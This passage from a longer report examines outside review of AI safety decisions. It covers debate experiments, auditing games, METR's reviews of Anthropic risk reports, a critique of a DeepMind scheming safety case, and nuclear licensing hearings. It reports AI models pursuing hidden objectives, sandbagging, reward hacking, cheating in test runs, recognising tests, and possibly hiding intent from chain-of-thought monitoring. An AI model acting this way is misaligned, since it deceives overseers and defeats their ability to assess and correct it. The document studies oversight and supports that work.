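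In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second model can then cast doubt on the whole claim without locating the exact error. The method's guarantee is mathematical and depends on assumptions about the debaters and the problem that may not hold in practice.

### Debates before human judges

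In the early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge could not see. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a short story that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who was sometimes arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who heard no arguments.

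In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues let AI judges see the same material as the debaters, and debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting the right passage. Such quoting is still useful for a release decision, because a board or regulator also has to rely on others to point out the relevant test logs, but critics can only do this if they have seen the logs.

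Debate has since helped human judges in a test where no text was hidden from them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a mistaken view, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 58% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI advocate, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, made no significant difference (51% before, 49% after).

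The gain is statistically significant, but 58% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The people who read debates started ten percentage points behind those who heard a single advocate, so part of their improvement may be a return to the average. The two groups' final scores were nine points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with only 80 to 90 people in each group.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Debate raised people's accuracy on factual claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3%.

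Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. A simple vote among people who had read the debate was right 63% of the time, up from 43% for a vote taken beforehand. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65%. In a separate group, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A safety board might therefore do better to record each member's view before the meeting, though its members, unlike these judges, could bring different expertise to the discussion.

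### When the judge is an AI

In the same study, debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these scores may already be out of date. Results were more favourable in the COVID-19 study, where AI judges given profiles of particular kinds of people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. However, the claims and their corrections may have been in those models' training data.

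On panels of identical AI judges, a minority judge with the right answer gave way in discussion more often than one with the wrong answer (26% against 18% on panels of three). The pattern reversed on panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. A developer that asks several copies of one model to review a safety case should not treat their reviews as independent opinions.

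Some of the variation between AI judges may depend on the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave one model programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second model acted as critic and, unlike a devil's advocate, could either agree or disagree with the first model's answers. A weaker judge then ruled on whether each answer was correct, and the researchers could check every ruling against the known solution.

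The critic improved the judge's score in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it.

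The critic mostly prevented the equivalent of false approvals. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic, and rejected correct answers about as often as without it. A single independent critique supplied nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this held for safety reviews, one well-informed written objection that someone checked could be more useful than a long hearing. But Elasky and colleagues caution that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and that they don't know whether the result holds where no program can check the answer.

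The experiments also suggest testing a critic before relying on it, to see whether it is more accurate than the judge on cases with known answers and whether the judge checks its claims. A company could run the same test with its human reviewers.

Debate can also be part of a model's training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the results as the first evidence that this training reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. They also cite a maths experiment in which the debaters became more accurate but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Similarly, developers who repeatedly submit safety cases to the same board could learn what persuades it.

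### Auditing games

Auditing games more closely resemble the work of an external reviewer. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can count how often auditors succeed.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a prominent early auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, even when this made the answers worse for users. Four teams then tried to find the objective. The three with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests as an ordinary customer would, did not.

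The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence for any particular detection rate. With three successes in four attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the game can't show how they would have done with another flaw. They also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than a reviewer with a 30-day deadline and no particular suspicion would have.

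*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Sandbagging could lead a reviewer to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A red team of three or four people prepared several models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team of similar size tried to identify them. To win outright, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that sandbagged and at 50% or less for every model that did not. It also had to give a referee understandable evidence for each accusation. Unlike a simple count of discovered flaws, this rule penalises false objections as well as false approvals.

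The blue team could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models, which hid some of their abilities, from innocent ones. Extra training on the task was the most effective way to bring out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A reviewer deciding whether to trust a model needs to settle that question, though one who only wants to know what the model can do might not.

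AI systems can also act as auditors. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the hidden-objective game to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42%. Running agents in parallel is an inexpensive way to search more, and today's agents are much more capable, but someone still has to decide which of the many findings are real.

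### Can AI judge safety work?

A model that is good at finding flaws may be poor at deciding which of them matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had judged better. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

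Some of the mistakes had little to do with safety. According to Baig and colleagues, swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that directly answered the immediate question, despite instructions not to. For the same reason, an AI reviewer might overrate a safety case that closely follows a regulator's template.

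Strong general ability did not guarantee good judgment. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the top models on general tests of autonomous work. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of individual models is largely unreliable.

The human results may be more troubling for anyone designing a review. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals, and at first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgments and 68% for those in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 77% estimate for human experts comes from pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues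 selected because one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality.

The task was artificial. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. Choosing the more promising research project also differs from deciding whether a safety claim is true, because there may be more definite evidence about the claim. But if specialists often disagree about which safety work is worth doing, a challenger may need to ask more than one of them whether a safety argument is sound.

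AI does far better where an experiment can settle the matter. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate program ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. This suggests that an AI reviewer could design and run further tests of a developer's claim, while people decide whether the results justify a release. The people's judgment would be less well tested than the AI's experimental skill.

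### Deciding without an answer key

A debate can only bring out facts that at least one side knows. In most debate experiments, the debaters either have the relevant text or know enough to work out the answer, and in an auditing game the red team knows what it planted. When a release board considers a frontier model, it has no answer key, and both the developer and its critic may be unaware of the most serious flaw.

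The experiments also tend to include about as many wrong answers as right ones. If unsafe models are much rarer in practice, a larger share of a reviewer's warnings will be false, and recipients may stop taking them seriously. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to help human judges assess an AI system even when they knew it was usually but not always right. A board that has approved ten models without a disaster is in a similar position.

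A board also has to decide cases in which it is not confident. In the study by Carro and colleagues, only 28% of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and those judges were right 75% of the time. A board could treat low confidence as a reason to delay, which would reduce false approvals but hold up many sound models.

The experiments are more useful for deciding how to choose and use a challenger than for estimating how many bad releases one would prevent. For example, a developer could test its reviewers on models with planted flaws before asking them to review a real one. The reviewers would probably find a larger share of the planted flaws than of the flaws in a real review, because someone had already thought of each planted flaw.

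## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments?

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has published the longest series of outside reviews of a developer's safety arguments. It reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It found errors in the company's evidence and reasoning, and Anthropic corrected some of them. But METR agreed in its first three reviews, and again in November 2026, that the risk of catastrophe was low. A different team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in 2026, mostly from public documents, and was far more critical.

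Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But developers give it model access and free usage, both of which it uses in its own research. METR therefore has no direct financial reason to please developers, but it does have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

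### The first Anthropic review

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on the risk of sabotage by two models it had already released, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a flaw in code that future models will run on. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

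METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR saw the unredacted draft of the report, sample data from alignment tests and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, and asked whether each was true.

One of these questions led to an important correction. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on being able to spot bad intentions there. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out suspicious thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its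 report. An uninvited critic could have asked the same question, but Anthropic would not have had to investigate.

METR also tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

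The main remaining disagreement was about what a model can do without writing anything down. METR accepted that Opus 4 probably couldn't conceal a complicated plan, but thought that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple enough to do by "instinct". This made the alignment tests less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage. The review's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier version to 3 and 9 in the final one, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. Both models stayed on the market throughout.

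### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which was also public by the time METR received the draft on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March, and METR's review appeared the following week.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two main objections. The first is that Opus 4.6 could probably detect that many of the alignment tests were artificial, so its good behaviour in them was weak evidence. The second is that the tests missed misbehaviour METR knew about. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although the two sets of runs weren't strictly comparable.

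The other objection is that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software around it. But three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that such conversations could pressure employees to give the reassuring answer.

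Private correspondence resolved several other objections. In one reply, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out covert sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections.

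METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is not available when deciding whether to release a model. The lack of incidents is also stronger evidence against some dangers than others, because a model that slowly undermined safety research might not cause a visible incident for a long time.

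METR's third review, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's separate claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The work began on 6 March and took about seven weeks. This time METR obtained the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes further problems with the survey:

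- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%". All 16 could have thought there was a 40% chance, and Anthropic could still have reported a unanimous no.
- The introduction told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
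- One of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question again, but the company counted that person as a no.

METR missed the third problem in its previous review, where it repeated the claim that all five employees had changed their answers. The problem became known only when METR later asked a narrower question and got more documents.

METR also found a problem that a perfect survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. But an AI that handled the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up research enormously, even if people still chose the direction. Showing that a model can't replace a researcher therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.

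METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of research. An approval can therefore be correct even when the argument for it is poor, but it is dangerous for a developer to reuse that argument for a more capable model.

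Anthropic was expected to correct the survey result, so METR prepared a second version of its review without that objection. METR (2026) published both and told readers to rely on the original. The summary of the second version reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, so anyone who read only that summary would not learn about the miscount.

### How much was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

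By August 2026, Anthropic's safety threshold was the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time its models reach this point. In its August risk report, the company said they had not reached it.

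Anthropic's policy apparently did not require an outside review of that report, because the requirement applies only to models that greatly accelerate AI research, and Anthropic had concluded that its own models were below that threshold. Its answer to the disputed question therefore helped determine whether a review was required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one anyway but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

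Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to review it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined data on training and computing power, looked at test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the other document, METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

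METR had also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

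The public sentence was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would probably have thought the company was some way from its threshold. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed the difference in tone.

METR was sceptical of alarming evidence too. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR also warned that its main index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

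Anthropic broadly accepted the findings. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

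This review came closer than METR's other reviews of Anthropic to changing a formal safety decision. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic had the same data and might have reached the same conclusion without a review. Anthropic changed its position on a threshold that affects which precautions it must take, but it did not withdraw a model.

### The DeepMind safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. It claimed that to do so, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

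If *H* is severe harm, *S* is stealth and *A* is awareness, the argument is:

- *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
- The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
- Therefore the model can't cause *H*.

DeepMind's argument is logically valid, and its conclusion holds even if Gemini turns out to have one of the two abilities. But the argument depends on its first step, that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. If that is false, a model's poor results on stealth tests are weak evidence that it is safe.

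*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people from outside the company, each working about one day a week for three months. They worked from published material, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The paper praises DeepMind for setting out its argument and tests so openly, then lists many defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail.

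Many of the reviewers' findings concern missing definitions. DeepMind's safety case did not specify what counted as severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment" but did not explain whether that meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. A model with access to those products could do far more damage, so it would need a stronger safety case. The case also had no clear expiry date, even though developers are trying to give models more situational awareness because it makes them more useful.

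The reviewers challenged the first step of DeepMind's argument with two accidents. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that the same should apply to AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only someone with access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

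DeepMind could answer that these were accidents, whereas its safety case is about a model with harmful aims, which would have to hide them. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike example is harder to dismiss, because a model that wanted to do similar damage would have to get only one bad update past ordinary checks, which takes much less skill than deceiving its overseers for months. The example shows that DeepMind needed a better argument for why such an attack would require exceptional stealth, though it doesn't prove that Gemini could carry one out.

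The reviewers then judged how well the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not show exceptional stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the stealth needed to do harm in real use. They rated the narrow and broad claims about situational awareness the same way.

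Invented figures show why the same low test scores can support the narrow claim, that a model is poor at the test tasks, much better than the broad claim, that it could not be dangerously stealthy in real use. Suppose a model that is poor at the tasks has a 90% chance of low scores, and one that is good at them has a 10% chance, perhaps because of a fault in the test. Low scores are then nine times as likely if the narrow claim is true as if it is false, and they raise a 50% belief in it to 90%. Now suppose a model that could be dangerously stealthy in real use still has a 60% chance of low scores, because the tests are artificial or the model holds back, while one that could not be has a 90% chance. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same scores raise a 50% belief in the broad claim to only 60%. The reviewers declined to publish numbers because they considered such estimates too subjective.

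Finally, they wrote three counter-cases:

- The tests can't establish that Gemini lacks dangerous abilities. They were narrow and overlapped with each other, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.
- Human oversight may not work on AI as it does on employees. AI acts faster and on a larger scale, copies of a model may all make the same mistake, and people who review its output get tired or come to trust it too much.
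- Testing the finished product isn't enough. As in aviation and nuclear power, a developer should also show that its engineering process and organisation are sound.

The first and third counter-cases would apply to almost any frontier model in 2026. The experiments in the previous section showed that auditors can't yet reliably detect sandbagging, so a reviewer who demanded proof of its absence would reject every model, including safe ones. The reviewers concede that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Their objections to undefined terms are easier to act on, because DeepMind could answer many by adding a few pages of explanation.

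The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be unfair to a research paper. Their review came out in April 2026, about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro became available, and they report no change to the model or the safety case.

### When outsiders changed a release

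The jailbreak claim that led to the nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of an outside finding interrupting a release. The claim interrupted the release because the US government acted on it.

Outsiders have also found problems before a release. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card and released a later version after further training. But it also said its own staff had seen similar problems in early snapshots, so it might well have made the changes without Apollo's advice.

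METR has tested OpenAI models before release too. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI became the first developer to answer METR's checklist of assumptions. Its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at first, but said it did so at the government's request.

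Other findings led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. In 2026 an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

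The Midas Project's complaint that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards had no such effect. OpenAI disputed it and left the model available.

These few cases suggest that developers respond faster to a specific fault they can reproduce than to a weakness in their argument. An engineer can confirm a security flaw and fix it without delaying anything else. When a reviewer objects that a test doesn't prove what the developer thinks it does, the developer can keep its decision and rewrite the explanation, as Anthropic did after METR's early reviews. The pattern may partly reflect what developers choose to publicize, since they have more reason to announce a fix than to announce that a critic persuaded them not to launch.

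### Who controls the published review

METR signs confidentiality agreements to get access, so Anthropic checks each review before publication. Both Anthropic's rights over the text and its use of them have varied.

| Review | Had the developer already released the model? | Developer's rights over the text | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Yes | Check it before publication | Made no changes |
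| METR, March 2026 | Yes | Redact or veto it | Had METR reword one minor objection |
| DeepMind safety case, April 2026 | Yes | Comment on a draft | No edits reported |
| METR, May 2026 | Yes | Redact or veto it | Made no redactions |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes, Mythos 5 | Redact or veto it | Made no redactions; suggested minor changes |
| METR on acceleration, November 2026 | Some of the models | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

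A developer's veto over publication can bias the public record even if it is never used, since a reviewer may soften its criticism to get the review published. During the March and May reviews, however, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have asked what the company was hiding if it had blocked publication. METR said it wanted to move away from general veto rights and let developers remove only sensitive information.

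The October 2026 review of the misalignment section in the August report was still subject to a veto and was much more limited than the November work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. They expect different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

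A reviewer can also examine the developer's own redactions. In the first review, METR considered whether each redaction matched its stated reason, whether it struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether it hid anything that mattered to the conclusion. METR thought the redactions were justified but asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added details to the public report. In March, METR examined five redactions and again found them reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have revealed part of one passage. Readers could not see the hidden text, but they knew that an outside reviewer had read it and did not think it changed the conclusion.

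The November assessment was less reassuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI use, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that figure.

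McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This reason is plausible, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence to competitors. This would be worthwhile because METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

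Redactions mattered less in a pilot assessment in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might escape the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four withheld anything important to the conclusions.

### How much the agreement is worth

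METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic about the level of risk is weak evidence that METR would catch an unsafe model. If one model in 20 is unsafe, a perfect reviewer who examined four models would approve all of them 81% of the time, because that is how often all four would be safe (0.95⁴). A reviewer who approved everything would do so 100% of the time. METR's four agreements are therefore almost as likely to come from a perfect reviewer as from one who approves everything, and two of them concerned the same model, Opus 4.6.

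The faults METR found are better evidence. A reviewer who approved everything would not have discovered the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, the miscounted survey answer or the difference between the two versions of the August report. Anthropic accepted the first two as errors, so they were not just differences of opinion. But finding mistakes in a report about a safe model is easier than recognising a dangerous model whose report looks sound.

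The DeepMind team was much more critical than METR, but this may not be because it was uninvited, since the two teams differed in other ways too. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, applied standards from older safety-critical industries and had little contact with the developer. METR could ask Anthropic about a doubt and drop it if the answer was good. If DeepMind had shared more documents, its reviewers might have dropped some objections and found others more serious.

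All of these reviews also depended on a developer's willingness to publish its argument or open its files. Companies that do neither are missing from these reviews, and their safety arguments may be worse. The DeepMind reviewers worried that their criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. A company that releases only a short statement that its model is safe gives reviewers much less to criticise than DeepMind did.

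## Did contested hearings make nuclear plants safer, or only slower to license?

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States must file its safety argument with a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975. People who live near the site may contest the argument at a hearing, as "intervenors". Intervenors lost most of their arguments in the hearings of the 1960s and 1970s, but cases in which they raised certain safety issues took much longer. Reactors that spent longer under review later reported fewer safety incidents, though nobody has established that the objections were the reason.

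### How an outsider gets a hearing

The applicant files a safety analysis, and the NRC's staff review it and often ask for changes. As of 1978, every application for a construction permit had needed design amendments to satisfy the staff, according to Linda Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body of experts that Congress established by law in 1957, carries out a second review. Most American reactors went through this process twice, once for a construction permit and again for an operating licence.

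An outsider must petition to intervene, show standing and submit at least one acceptable contention. Standing is easier to show than in ordinary courts, because the NRC generally presumes it for anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor. An acceptable contention is harder to produce. It must fall within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the NRC has to make. The petitioner must support it with facts or expert opinion and identify the disputed part of the application. In an extreme case from the early 1970s, opponents of the McGuire plant in North Carolina listed 223 issues, and the licensing board allowed about a dozen.

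A board, normally of three judges with legal and technical expertise, hears the admitted contentions. The applicant, the NRC's staff and the intervenor submit evidence, mostly in writing. In most modern hearings the judges question the witnesses themselves, so the procedure is partly inquisitorial. The losing side can appeal to the NRC's commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) reports a six-to-three ruling that only people the NRC has admitted as parties may challenge its final licensing decision in court. Someone refused at the contention stage can therefore challenge that refusal, but not the licence.

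Intervenors may not attack the NRC's regulations, except in very unusual circumstances. When Cohen wrote, for example, one regulation capped the radiation dose a plant could give any member of the public at 0.5 rem a year. An intervenor could not argue that this limit was too high, but could argue that a particular plant's releases were not "as low as is reasonably achievable", which the regulations also required. Objections to the limit belonged in a rulemaking, a separate proceeding that sets standards for all plants.

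### What intervenors won

Cohen studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974, using rulings published up to 1978. Of the 92 cases resolved before 1977, 18% had no intervenor and 33% had a well-funded one. She sorted the intervenors' objections into six types and recorded how the regulator finally resolved each one. She estimated how many months each type added to a case, controlling for the year of the application because the AEC's workload and rules were changing quickly.

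| Type of issue | Times raised | Rejected or set aside | Estimated months added (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| The plant's effects on the environment | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | 11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | 7.1 (3.2) |
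| Conduct of the hearing | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Only the estimates for accidents and for quality assurance, evacuation and security are clearly different from zero. The others are smaller than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

Excluding complaints about the conduct of the hearing, intervenors lost on 87 of 103 issues by Cohen's subtotals. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) puts the number of losses at 89. Intervenors won four major victories, all on environmental questions, and another ten objections led to minor changes, monitoring or tests. They won nothing on accidents, quality assurance, evacuation or security. Boards often let them argue these points, then ruled that the objection was to a general standard and so did not belong in one plant's case.

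Yet the safety objections that always failed were associated with the longest delays. Cohen estimated that an application filed in 1970 would take about 29 months if nobody intervened and 40 months if someone raised the risk of accidents.

Cohen found no sign that complaints about procedure added time, although they came up in 94% of the cases with well-funded intervenors. This suggests that legal manoeuvres were not the main cause of the delay from intervenors. She concluded that the regulator's own staff were unsure about reactor safety, and that safety objections led to more discussion and more careful review. The boards could have excluded these "generic" issues from the start, and she took their willingness to hear them as evidence that the boards shared the concern.

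Cohen's figures also fit other explanations. Intervenors may have raised accident risks mostly at plants with difficult sites, which would have taken longer to license anyway. Or the staff may have spent the extra months preparing a stronger case against objections they never took seriously. Cohen warned that her sample was small and her model simple, and that the exact number of months might not predict delays in other cases.

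### Changes that a count of rulings misses

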